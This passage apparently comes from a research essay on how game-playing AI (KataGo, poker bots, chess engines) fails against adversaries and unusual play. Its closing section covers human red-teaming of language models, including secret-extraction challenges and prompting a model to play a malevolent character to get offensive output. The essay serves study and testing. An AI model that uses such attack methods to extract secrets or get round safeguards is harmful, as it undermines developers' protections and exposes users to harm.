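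The defense also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final defender by playing normal Go. The defender was still far better than any human, so this seems a reasonable trade for anyone who expects to face adversaries.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Nine rounds is not many, and in three of them the adversary made little progress, so the defender may not have learned much from the next round. More efficient ways of finding attacks would allow more rounds. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, or letting the program keep learning while an adversary trains against it. All their adversaries trained against fixed programs.

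### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. On July 29, 2026, its developers released the first official version that supports transformers, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. They began switching self-play to the transformers in late August. In mid-September, they thought training problems were still limiting the transformers. Tseng and colleagues had found their own transformer weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation, so their result on ordinary playing strength is out of date.

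Playing better doesn't guarantee better resistance to attack. As Tseng and colleagues' transformer improved during training, it became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary. But it was trained without ring positions and was much weaker than KataGo is now, so it is a poor guide to how often the 2026 networks would lose.

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and their 56% win rate at 65,536 visits applies only to that network. Beating the old adversaries would not show that the 2026 networks are no longer vulnerable, because the May 2024 network had also learned to beat them before it lost to a new one. A convincing test would require training new adversaries against the 2026 networks and reporting the results at high visit counts.

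## Which poker strategies did people and programs leave untried?

Programmers deliberately left most of the possible bets out of early poker programs to make the game small enough to solve. Human players also neglected many bets that the rules allowed, some of which were probably good.

### Two-player no-limit hold'em

In this version of poker, each player holds two private cards. Five public cards appear during a hand, the first three together and the other two one at a time. There is a round of betting before any public cards appear and another after each deal, four in total. If neither player folds (gives up the hand), the best five-card combination of private and public cards wins the pot.

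At the start of each hand, one player must make a bet called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much, called the small blind. In the matches described below, the big blind was 100 chips and both players started every hand with 20,000. "No-limit" means that a player can bet any amount up to all of their remaining chips. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, put the game's number of decision points at 10^161, compared with about 10^13 in a version with fixed bet sizes.

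Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

### Plays that people avoided

The player with the small blind acts first, and can fold, raise, or call by adding 50 chips. This call is known as limping, and many players look down on it. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) quotes a popular strategy book by Phil Gordon, who writes that "Limping is for Losers" and that anyone who limps is almost certainly a bad player.

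Ganzfried helped build Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University whose name is Latin for "I limp". In spring 2015, Claudico played 80,000 hands against four of the best specialists in the two-player game, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. It limped with close to 10% of its hands, and the professionals' analysis suggested that it made money on those hands overall.

Limping costs the small blind only 50 chips and brings the pot to 200, so if nobody bet again, it would break even with a 25% chance of winning. But the opponent can bet again, and will do so more often if limping is a sign of weak cards. Les said in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that Claudico limped with too many bad hands and so revealed when it was weak.

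Les and Ganzfried could both be right, since profits on the better limped hands may have outweighed losses on the worse ones. But an overall profit doesn't show that limping was better than raising, which might have earned more with the same cards. Poker results are also very noisy. The human players beat Claudico by a wide margin, but even over 80,000 hands the result was not statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and the roughly 8,000 limped hands are weaker evidence than that.

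People also kept to a few bet sizes, usually between half the pot and the whole pot. Claudico sometimes bet only a tenth of the pot and sometimes bet all its chips, for example 20,000 into a pot of 500. Kim told Ganzfried that the very large bets had been profitable too.

There is a good theoretical case for very large bets. Ganzfried describes a simplified game, solved by Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen, in which one player is equally likely to have a winning or losing hand, and only that player knows which. The pot is 1, and the informed player can check, which means betting nothing, or bet any amount up to n. The other player can then call or fold.

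If the informed player bets n, the other player should call with probability 1 / (1 + n). A bluff then wins 1 when the other player folds and loses n when they call, so it breaks even on average. A winning hand earns the pot plus n whenever the other player calls. Averaged over winning and losing hands, the informed player earns

½ × (1 + n / (1 + n))

| Bet, as a multiple of the pot | Share of losing hands to bluff with | Chance of a call | Average earnings |
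|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0% | – | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.95 |

In this game, a bigger bet always earns more, even at a million times the pot. In real poker the bettor rarely knows for certain who is ahead, so huge bets are right only in some situations. Ganzfried thought that even the best human players probably made them too rarely.

Very large bets are also easy to get wrong. In one hand Claudico bet about 19,000 into a pot of about 1,700 as a bluff. Three of the public cards were spades, so the opponent could have had a flush, and Claudico held no spade. Holding even the three of spades would have made the bluff better, because the opponent would have had fewer possible flushes. Claudico's calculations grouped hands with a low spade together with hands that had none, since both were worthless if the opponent called.

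Polk thought this made the large bets a significant weakness. Claudico's developers agreed, and partway through the match they removed these bets from the program's final betting round on theoretical grounds, although Kim's later account suggests that the bets had been making money.

### Convention, effort or good judgment?

Unpleasantness alone doesn't seem to explain why people avoided these plays, because top players were already competing for large prizes that should have outweighed it. Ganzfried mentions an earlier match in which Polk won $740,000 over 15,000 hands. Physical effort and tedium can't explain why players avoided huge bets either, since pushing in 20,000 chips takes no longer than pushing in 500.

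The hard part is working out when to make such a bet and what to do next. Three possible sizes for each of four bets give 3^4 = 81 sequences to prepare for, and ten sizes give 10,000. In the 2016 matches that Moravčík and colleagues organized, professionals took a median of 9.6 seconds over each decision. That leaves little time for calculation, so it is sensible to keep to a few familiar sizes.

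Players did change their habits when software took over some of this work. Les told Business Insider that people had improved by studying with programs such as PioSOLVER and PokerSnowie. Reraises in the first betting round, for example, were often 50% larger than before. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports that Polk later prepared for a match against Daniel Negreanu with a program called Supremus and won about $1.2 million.

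This fits the prediction that people will take up a difficult strategy once a tool makes it easier. But the software also showed players which bets were profitable, and they may not have known that before. We can't tell from the evidence whether players had avoided these bets because the calculations took too much effort or because they didn't know the answer. The two explanations are closely related, since people stay ignorant of things that are hard to work out.

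Convention probably mattered too. Gordon's book treats limping as a mark of a bad player, which gives readers a reason to avoid it even where it might work. The rule may be good advice for most readers, since Gordon meant it for every kind of game, and a limper has more opponents to beat at a full table than in the two-player game.

Claudico's successor, Libratus, beat four top professionals in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes its victory to "challenging long-standing human habits" and to exploiting patterns in what people expect. Sandholm writes in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that Libratus was difficult to play against because it changed its bet sizes after every hand. It raised or lowered them all by a random percentage between 0 and 8.

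Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, say that it mostly did not try to exploit its opponents. Its unfamiliar bets could still have caused people to make mistakes, but it is hard to tell how much those mistakes contributed to its victory. *Playing the Player* (2025) notes that the Libratus hands were never made public.

The hands played by Pluribus, a later program for games with several players, are public. *Rational AI* (2021) counts about 10,000 hands over 67 sessions against 13 people. Before an adjustment for luck, Pluribus had lost money overall. The sample could show how often Pluribus made an unconventional bet, but it is too small to be good evidence of whether a rare bet was profitable.

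### How Claudico misread its opponents' bets

Claudico could make bets that people neglected, but it had gaps of its own. Like most strong poker programs of the time, it learned an abstraction, a smaller version of the game:

1. The programmers chose a short list of bet sizes, and an algorithm put similar hands into groups.
2. Over several months, 961 processor cores computed an approximate equilibrium for the smaller game, a strategy that would be hard for anyone to exploit.
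3. In a real game, Claudico looked up its move in this strategy. If the opponent had bet an amount that was not on the list, Claudico treated it as a nearby amount that was.

The last step is called *action translation*. Claudico chose between the two nearest sizes at random. If A is the smaller size, B is the larger and x is the real bet, all as fractions of the pot, the probability of treating x as A is

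(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

For example, suppose an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2. The nearest options on the list are no bet at all (A = 0) and a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). The probability of reading the bet as no bet is then

(0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6

The rest of the time, Claudico treats the bet as 125. Either way, the pot size it uses is now wrong, and later bets can increase the error.

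One such error made Claudico fold an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in about half its chips. The hand would have won about 33% of the time against its opponent's pair of nines. If calling meant putting in its last 10,000 chips to compete for a pot of 40,000, Claudico needed to win only 25% of the time, so folding was a blunder. But it had treated an earlier raise as a smaller one, so it chose its move as if it had put in only about 7,000 chips. On those figures, it would have had to add 13,000 and win 32.5% of the time, which would have made folding a close decision.

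In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on Claudico's list. Claudico had only about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, but it did. It later folded a strong hand after committing about three quarters of its chips. Polk reviewed the records of both hands with the developers and agreed that Claudico's moves would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the program assumed.

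Adding a few more bet sizes would not have solved the problem, because gaps would have remained between them. Ganzfried also mentions programs that corrected the error by making bad bets they would not otherwise make, just to bring the pot back to a size in the smaller game.

Claudico lost the match by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 92 mbb per hand. Nobody has calculated how much of the loss came from translation, but Polk considered translation Claudico's biggest weakness. Ganzfried warned that rare mistakes could add up against people who knew about them and tried to cause them.

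The professionals were looking for weaknesses. Les told Business Insider that against a computer there was no need to worry about "how ridiculous your strategy may look". This is some of the best evidence that embarrassment affects how people play poker, but it isn't conclusive, because Les also mentioned what a human opponent would be thinking. An opponent who sees a ridiculous strategy may think less of the player, but may also work out how to beat it.

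### A cheap way to test poker programs

As in Go, the game is too large for anyone to compute a best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simpler test called *local best response*. Their tester has access to the program's strategy, though not to its cards. It plays as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it assigns equal probability to every pair of cards that the program might hold.
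2. After each of the program's moves, it raises the probability of the pairs with which the program would often make that move, and lowers the others.
3. On its own turn, it calculates the average result of each possible bet, assuming that there will be no more betting afterwards.
4. It makes the most profitable move, or folds if every other move would lose chips.

Suppose the pot is P and the tester is considering a bet of b. The program would fold with probability f, and the tester would win with probability w if the program called. The bet is then worth

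f × P + (1 − f) × (w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × b)

If the pot and the bet are both 1,000, the program folds half the time, and the tester wins 40% of the time when called, then betting is worth 500 + 0.5 × (800 − 600) = 600. Checking is worth only 500 if the tester has an even chance of winning, so the tester bets.

The tester looks only one move ahead, so its winnings are a lower bound on how much the program can lose. Lisý and Bowling tried it on four programs from an annual computer poker competition, and on a fifth that distinguished every possible hand but planned for only two bet sizes, the pot and all of a player's chips. In the results below, the tester always checked or called in the first two rounds and bet only in the last two.

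| Program | Tester's winnings with pot-sized and all-in bets (mbb per hand) | Tester's winnings with 56 bet sizes (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | −536 | 2,403 |

Each of the competition programs could lose over 3,180 mbb per hand, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. The competition had not revealed this weakness. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in 2016, and less than 24 mbb per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with one another.

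The tester did much better when it waited to bet. Against Hyperborean 2014, it won only 574 mbb per hand when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, because it bet too much too early. It won 4,675 when it called in the first two rounds whatever its cards, which meant limping with every hand in the small blind. This doesn't show that limping is good in general, since few players know their opponent's exact strategy.

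The competition programs lost heavily even to pot-sized and all-in bets, which were almost always on their own lists and so did not need to be translated. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 when the tester used only bets from the program's list, about as much as it lost to the 56 sizes. Unusual bets were therefore not the main problem, and Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the grouping of cards, which makes a program play different hands in the same way.

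Schmid instead blames translation for the programs' losses to the tester. That explanation fits the full-card program much better than the others. The full-card program beat the tester by 536 mbb per hand when the tester stuck to the two sizes on the program's list, but lost 2,403 when the tester could choose from 56. With only a few extra sizes, including two, four and eight times the pot, the tester still won 1,849. Choosing at random between the nearest sizes, as Claudico did, reduced the program's 2,403 loss only to about 1,981.

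The program began losing when it faced bets beyond those on its list, which suggests that the cause was its designers' simplification rather than people's habits. The program was not copying people, who rarely bet eight times the pot. Its designers had left that bet out to save memory, and even with only two bet sizes, its strategy took up almost two terabytes.

A program can beat the tester and still be exploitable. The full-card program beat the tester within its own bet sizes, but a full best response using the same sizes would have won 90 mbb per hand against it.

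### How Libratus filled its gaps

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017 against Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Brown and Sandholm calculated that luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches.

It also began with an abstraction, a smaller version of the game, and learned a strategy for it by playing against itself, without any human games. In each practice hand, one side explored the available bets instead of trying only those that looked best. Later in training, it skipped most of the bets that had done badly but still tried them occasionally. This makes it less likely than AlphaGo Zero to abandon a good move after poor early results, but it cannot try a bet that the abstraction leaves out.

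Most of that list came from other programs. In the short paper *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm say they analyzed the most common bets of earlier competition winners. An algorithm optimized some sizes for the first few bets of a hand, but the rest were mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Programmers had picked Claudico's sizes by hand, so human ideas about sensible bets could have reached later programs this way, even though none of them trained on human play. Nobody seems to have tested this.

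Libratus had two ways to deal with bets that were not on its list. One, which it used from the third betting round and sometimes earlier, was to work out a new strategy each time the opponent bet. If the opponent bet 150 and the list contained only 100 and 200, Libratus would build a small game that began with a bet of exactly 150 and solve it before replying.

Libratus could not solve this small game in isolation, because an opponent might bet 150 with different cards than it expected. So for every hand the opponent could hold, it estimated how much they would have earned from the best bet on the list. It then looked for a reply that would give them no more than this, so they would gain nothing by choosing an unusual size. Brown and Sandholm proved that if these estimates are off by at most some amount, the whole strategy's exploitability is within twice that amount of the lowest any such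 replies could achieve.

They tested the method on a small poker game with three bet sizes, but gave the program only two of them. When the program treated the missing bet as one of those two, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb per hand. When it solved a new game that included the missing bet, the figure fell to 119. The drop is strong evidence that the missing option had caused most of the weakness.

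In the first two rounds, Libratus usually still translated bets. To reduce the errors, it had a long list of bet sizes for those rounds, with more for its opponent than for itself. Each night during the match, it also picked about three first-round bets that the professionals had used most often and that were furthest from any size on the list. It computed proper replies to them by morning.

The professionals were therefore helping to repair the program as they attacked it. Each repair worked against every future opponent, because Libratus learned a sound reply to the bet instead of a way to exploit the people who had made it. But Libratus added only bets that someone had tried, so it would have missed any first-round bet that all four professionals avoided out of habit. They had good reason to experiment, because they shared a $200,000 prize pool and earned more for doing better than their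 teammates.

### DeepStack and exploitability since then

DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, avoided translation by computing a new strategy before each move, starting from the actual pot. It chose its own bets from only a few sizes but could respond to a bet of any size. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won by 492 mbb per hand.

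DeepStack also avoided one of the usual limits of self-play. Moravčík and colleagues trained its neural networks to estimate the value of poker situations using millions of randomly generated ones, deliberately including combinations of hands that good players would be unlikely to have. Earlier programs' habits still had some influence, because the researchers chose pot sizes to resemble those in the programs' games against each other.

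The local best response tester could not beat DeepStack. It lost 383 mbb per hand with pot-sized and all-in bets, and 775 with the 56 bet sizes. Unlike DeepStack, the full-card program lost heavily when the tester changed its bets, though it had beaten the tester in one setting. Moravčík and colleagues say the result shows that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search, but does not prove that it has none.

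The results from human players also call for some caution. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) note that DeepStack's opponents were not elite players and that it never beat the best earlier programs. Their own program beat two of those using an ordinary four-core processor. By 2021 Schmid considered methods based on abstraction mostly obsolete, so we can infer little about poker programs in 2026 from the enormous losses that Lisý and Bowling measured.

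Researchers still look for a program's weaknesses by training an opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. In a small three-player version of the game, an opponent trained to beat an early Solly won about 1.0 units per round. Self-play made Solly harder to exploit, but opponents trained against later versions still won about 0.25 units per round.

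Researchers often use tiny games to get exact figures. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses Leduc hold'em, which has only 288 distinct decision points. Some of its test opponents played slightly wrong everywhere but made no large blunder, and a best response could still win between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand from them. A program can thus be quite exploitable without one striking weakness like Claudico's misread bets, and a person looking for a trick to repeat might never notice.

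## Do chess engines lose to patience?

In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top chess program of the time, by blocking the board and moving pieces back and forth until Rybka weakened its own position. The game shows that a dull strategy can beat a strong machine, but it is poor evidence about training data because programmers had largely written Rybka's rules for evaluating positions by hand. Neural engines and models trained on human games are a better test.

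### 271 moves in three minutes

Each player had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added after each move. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes how it went:

1. Nakamura let Rybka advance its pawns and gain space until the two sides' pawns completely blocked each other.
2. Nakamura gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Players usually count a rook as five pawns and a bishop or knight as three, so Rybka gained about four pawns' worth of material. But rooks need open lines, and there were none.
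3. Both sides shuffled their pieces. Under the fifty-move rule, the game is a draw once each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.
4. As the limit approached, Rybka gave up a pawn to avoid the draw, which was a serious mistake.
5. Rybka was now very short of time and missed a defense that would have held. Nakamura broke through, turned most of the surviving pawns into bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate after 271 moves.

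Nakamura averaged less than 0.7 seconds per move. The number of moves made the game tedious, but it can't have lasted more than six minutes. Its length probably hurt Rybka more than Nakamura, because each shuffling move used up time the engine needed for searching once the position opened.

Nakamura had practiced. Copeland remembers, a little shakily, watching masters on the Internet Chess Club find such strategies by trial and error against engines that repeated the same mistakes every game. The chess blogger Mackenzie passes on a reader's account of Nakamura using blockades to draw one-minute games against a computer. The computer's rating was 3600 and Nakamura's was 3300. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected score is

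1 / (1 + 10^(300/400)) ≈ 0.15

A draw counts as half a point, so each draw raised Nakamura's rating. This fits the idea that people will use a dull strategy when the reward is large enough, although the effort here was small.

### The horizon effect and fortresses

An engine like Rybka looks a limited number of moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches. It can't account for anything that happens later, a limitation programmers call the *horizon effect*. Before a world championship game in 2004, Vladimir Kramnik relied on an engine that rated a prepared line as winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, had let an engine run longer and found that the line lost to a mating attack.

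Looking further ahead helps less against a *fortress*, a position in which the side with less material has sealed off every way in. Copeland's *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* gives an example by the physicist Roger Penrose. Black has far more pieces but can't make progress, and White can safely move back and forth forever. An engine that counts pieces will find the same extra pieces ten or thirty moves later, so it keeps rating Black as winning.

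The two problems together can explain Rybka's mistake. Suppose an engine searches 20 turns ahead, counting each side's turns separately. It scores a blocked position as +4 because of its extra material, and a draw as 0. The fifty-move rule ends the game in a draw after 100 turns of shuffling. For the first 80, the draw is beyond the engine's search, so it scores shuffling as +4. After that, the search reaches the draw and the score for shuffling falls to 0, so the engine chooses a pawn move that it scores as +2. If that move loses, but only after 30 turns, the search doesn't reach the loss before the engine plays it.

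Mackenzie's own game against the engine Fritz 7 in 2004 went similarly but ended in a draw. The board was completely blocked by move 45. Fritz shuffled its pieces until move 94, when it moved a pawn just before the limit. It did the same on move 142, and the game ended on move 192. Fritz was playing at reduced strength, but a later version at full strength still rated Fritz's side 2.6 pawns ahead after fifteen minutes of analysis.

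Mackenzie wrote that any person could see within fifteen seconds that the position was hopeless for Fritz. But in a postscript, he found several ways for Fritz to try to win, and had to analyze them carefully to show that they failed. Even strong players misjudge fortresses. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a 1970 game in which Laszlo Hazai offered a queen for a knight to seal the board. Arshak Petrosian took the queen and could only draw, although he would have won if he had waited before taking it.

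### What Rybka's loss proves

Rybka lost because of its scoring rules and the limits of its search. Adding every blocked game ever played to a database would not have changed how it valued a rook. Its programmers may have neglected blocked positions because people rarely play them, but that is speculation.

The strategy also fails one of the tests for human reluctance, which is whether it works against competent people. A person in Rybka's position would normally accept the draw or open the board before it was completely blocked. Nakamura gave up two rooks expecting Rybka to do neither. Players who avoid this strategy against people are mostly using good judgment.

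Garry Kasparov also played differently against a machine in his 1997 match with IBM's Deep Blue. He chose the unusual Mieses Opening to get the computer away from its stored opening moves. This backfired, and he later complained that he had played "anti-Kasparov chess" as well as anti-computer chess. The strategy meant giving up familiar positions rather than enduring boredom. Kramnik did better against Deep Fritz in 2002, winning two games by slowly building advantages that lay beyond its search, but such patient play is common against people too.

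### Neural engines and positions made to fool them

Unlike Rybka, AlphaZero had no hand-written scoring rules. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested it on 53 positions that included Penrose's, other fortresses and variations on them. They counted a position as solved if AlphaZero's estimate of the result after a search was close to the correct result.

The researchers then retrained AlphaZero, starting half of its practice games from puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. They held back some positions to test whether what it learned would carry over to new ones.

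| Training | Test positions solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 4% |
| Half of games started from the puzzles | 96% |
| The same, with more exploration and the fifty-move count already under way in some games | 100% |
| 36 positions, tested on 17 others of the same kinds | 88% |
| 36 positions, tested on Penrose's original and its variations | 12% |

Adding the missing positions clearly helped, so AlphaZero struggled at least partly because its training lacked them. As with KataGo's ring-shaped groups, training on one kind of position did little to improve play in another. The last change in the third row, starting some games with the count as high as 80, is particularly relevant to patience. The count normally starts at zero, so a practice game needs 100 turns of shuffling to reach the draw. The higher starting counts let AlphaZero learn from the outcome after far fewer turns.

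The 4% figure understates how well the best version of AlphaZero did. It comes from a quickly trained version that examined a million positions per puzzle. A fully trained version that examined 100 million solved 45%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Zahavy and colleagues used two different tolerances for what counted as correct.

Other engines also failed to solve much of the set. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 8, which used hand-written scoring, solved 32%. Stockfish 15, which uses a neural network, solved 57%. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses, solved 58%. If missing training data were the whole explanation, the engine with hand-written scoring should not have done worst.

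Human reluctance is also an unlikely explanation for AlphaZero's gap, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. People had composed or chosen many of the positions to fool computers, and such positions are rare in anyone's games because they require very odd arrangements of pieces.

Leela Chess Zero, a public engine based on AlphaZero's methods, has similar trouble. Zahavy and colleagues summarize tests by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who collected fortresses and varied them by adding or removing pieces. Even the best Leela network failed on some of these positions after a million simulations. Often it had hardly explored the right move, and in other cases it chose the right move but misjudged the position. More exploration improved the results.

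*Chess AI* (2021) reports a similar failure on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed position. Stockfish found the solution after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions, while Leela searched the wrong moves deeply. One would expect this error from an engine that uses a neural network to choose which moves to focus on.

These tests all use positions that a person chose in advance. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against Leela Chess Zero, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. The chess results are also much weaker evidence of an exploitable flaw, because a fortress usually saves a draw, whereas the Go attacks won most of their games.

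Chess may also have fewer such tricks. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that it is transitive, meaning roughly that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Go adversaries broke that pattern by beating KataGo and losing to amateurs. But Zahavy and colleagues were trying to explain why cleverer ways of choosing training opponents hadn't helped AlphaZero, and only an attack on a chess engine would show whether their suggestion applies here.

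### Models trained on human games

Models that copy human games are a more direct test of what people leave out. The model in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) learned from 16 million games on the website Lichess, with no built-in knowledge of chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026), Balogh and Jelasity trained new models on the same games. Their basic model made legal moves 99.85% of the time in human games it hadn't seen.

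They then tested the model against two opponents. One made random legal moves. The other chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The model failed if it made an illegal move or declared the game over too soon. Some games began with moves from human games and others with random legal moves.

| Opening | Failures against random moves | Failures against the adversary |
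|---|---|---|
| From human games | 11% | About 39% |
| 10 random moves per side | 24% | 67% |
| 20 random moves per side | 36% | 79% |
| 30 random moves per side | 50% | 86% |

The rules are the same in every row, so the model had not fully learned them. It had learned which moves people tend to play, which was enough only while the game looked like a human one. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a model trained this way can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, because good games contain neither. By the same reasoning, it can't distinguish either kind from moves that people skip because they are tedious. However, random openings contain mostly bad moves, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from tedium.

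Some of these models could lose to patience for a simpler reason. Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 turns, or 75 moves per side, as earlier researchers had done. Many of the models, especially those trained on large datasets to predict every legal move, suddenly became very unreliable once a game passed that length. Nakamura's win over Rybka was more than three times as long. An opponent might beat such a model by shuffling pieces until it made an illegal move, but the cutoff would be at least partly responsible for the weakness.

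General-purpose language models also do worse in strange positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested them on 500 well-known positions, 500 that followed ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. Their moves got worse from each group to the next, and illegal moves became much more common. When the models did little or no reasoning before answering, their play in the third group was about as bad as choosing legal moves at random.

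More reasoning helped, but the same amount of reasoning text helped less in unfamiliar positions. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the size of the gap may be out of date. Randomly placed pieces are also a harsher test than a tedious opponent could easily produce.

### Does resignation hide the endings?

People usually resign a hopeless game because playing it out wastes time and many consider it rude, so the rest of the game is often missing from the record. Of the Lichess games that Balogh and Jelasity used, 70% ended before the rules required it, through resignation, an agreed draw or, rarely, a player running out of time. In Millionbase, a collection of high-quality games, the figure was 94%.

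A dataset with a lower share of completed games may still have enough examples. The other 30% of the Lichess collection is about 4.8 million games, while the 500,000 games from Millionbase include only about 28,000 that reached an end under the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether their models could recognize checkmate and stalemate (a draw because the player to move has no legal move). A model had to predict the end of the game after the final move and not before. The Lichess model did this in 31% of games, compared with 25% for a model trained on 8 million Stockfish games and 68% for one trained on 10 million random games. The Stockfish games were all played to the end, so resignation can't be the main reason for the low scores.

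It may still have some influence. In another test, the Lichess model chose the moves for both sides, and the researchers replaced any illegal moves by White. The model declared the game over too soon in 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%. Balogh and Jelasity think the model was partly copying the unfinished games in its training data. But the Stockfish model, which had no unfinished games to copy, also stopped too soon in 14% of games.

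None of this measures whether a model can finish a winning endgame. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) comes closer, with puzzles that require checkmate in one to three moves. A small model trained only on positions from 1,050 Stockfish games solved 2% of them, while the same kind of model trained on chess puzzles solved 72%. But the puzzle collection was about 244 times larger, and the first model found a legal move in only 28% of positions. It had hardly learned to play, so its failure is weak evidence about endgames in particular.

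A fairer experiment would train two models on the same human games, but for one model, an engine would first play the resigned games to the end. If the model trained on the completed games were better at finishing won games against a stubborn opponent, and extra training on ordinary positions did not help as much, resignation would be a good explanation for the difference.

### Can people still beat engines this way?

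Blockades have become much less useful since 2008. Copeland reports a broad consensus that the best players might get a few draws with White against a top engine but would have no hope of winning. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura more recently used similar tactics to draw with a chess bot called Mittens. A draw is a much smaller achievement than the win over Rybka.

In 2025 Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of online blitz games 14–2 to an engine that started each game without one of its knights. McShane explains that the engine's developers had adapted Leela Chess Zero specifically for this handicap. An ordinary game never begins with a knight missing, so they were preparing the engine for positions that its normal training would not cover.

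The strongest engines can still misjudge fortresses, at least in games against each other. In April 2025, Stockfish rated its position against Leela as almost certainly winning. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress that Stockfish could not break, even by giving up a rook. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

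## What do people who test language models leave untested?

Human reluctance explained little about the weaknesses of game programs. It could matter more for language models, because developers rely partly on people to find the models' weaknesses.

Testers' reluctance hides a weakness in a model only if they avoid an attack because it is tiring, upsetting or illegal, and the attack works when someone tries it. Much of the research on testers shows only that they avoid something, or have reason to.

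### How a red-teaming exercise works

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attacked AI systems for a living, studied such attacks or managed the work. The usual process had four steps:

1. The team guesses what harm the system might do.
2. It designs attacks that might cause that harm.
3. It runs the attacks and records what the system does.
4. It reports the failures and suggests fixes.

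A manager often supplied the guesses about what might go wrong. One tester at a social media company divided a list of keywords with three colleagues, and they discussed nothing outside it. Another tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Using a list makes scoring simple, since the chatbot either repeats a term or doesn't, but it gives testers little reason to look for anything else. Testing also came late. Eleven interviewees said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release.

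Public competitions give attackers more freedom. On Crucible, a free platform from the security company Dreadnode, most challenges hide a secret that users try to get out of a chatbot, and the platform automatically checks whether they have succeeded. Users could take their time, and those who solved the hardest challenge took an average of 80 days from their first message, including breaks.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe a paid exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 US crowdworkers, most of whom earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The workers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly, usually in one to four turns. After each turn, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0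 to 4.

The testers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field still lacks a standard definition of success. A company that reports more failures may simply have tested more, as the Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns, so counting failures doesn't solve this problem.

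About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's dataset, so the data mostly reflects what a small group thought to try. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common subjects. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code. They found that one model produced offensive material when they asked it to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the workers' data. Asking a model to play a villain is no more tiring or embarrassing than asking it for insults, so the workers probably didn't think of it.

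### Do testers avoid tedious attacks?

Attacking a chatbot can take hundreds of slightly different messages, which a short program can send. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 Crucible users on 30 challenges. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

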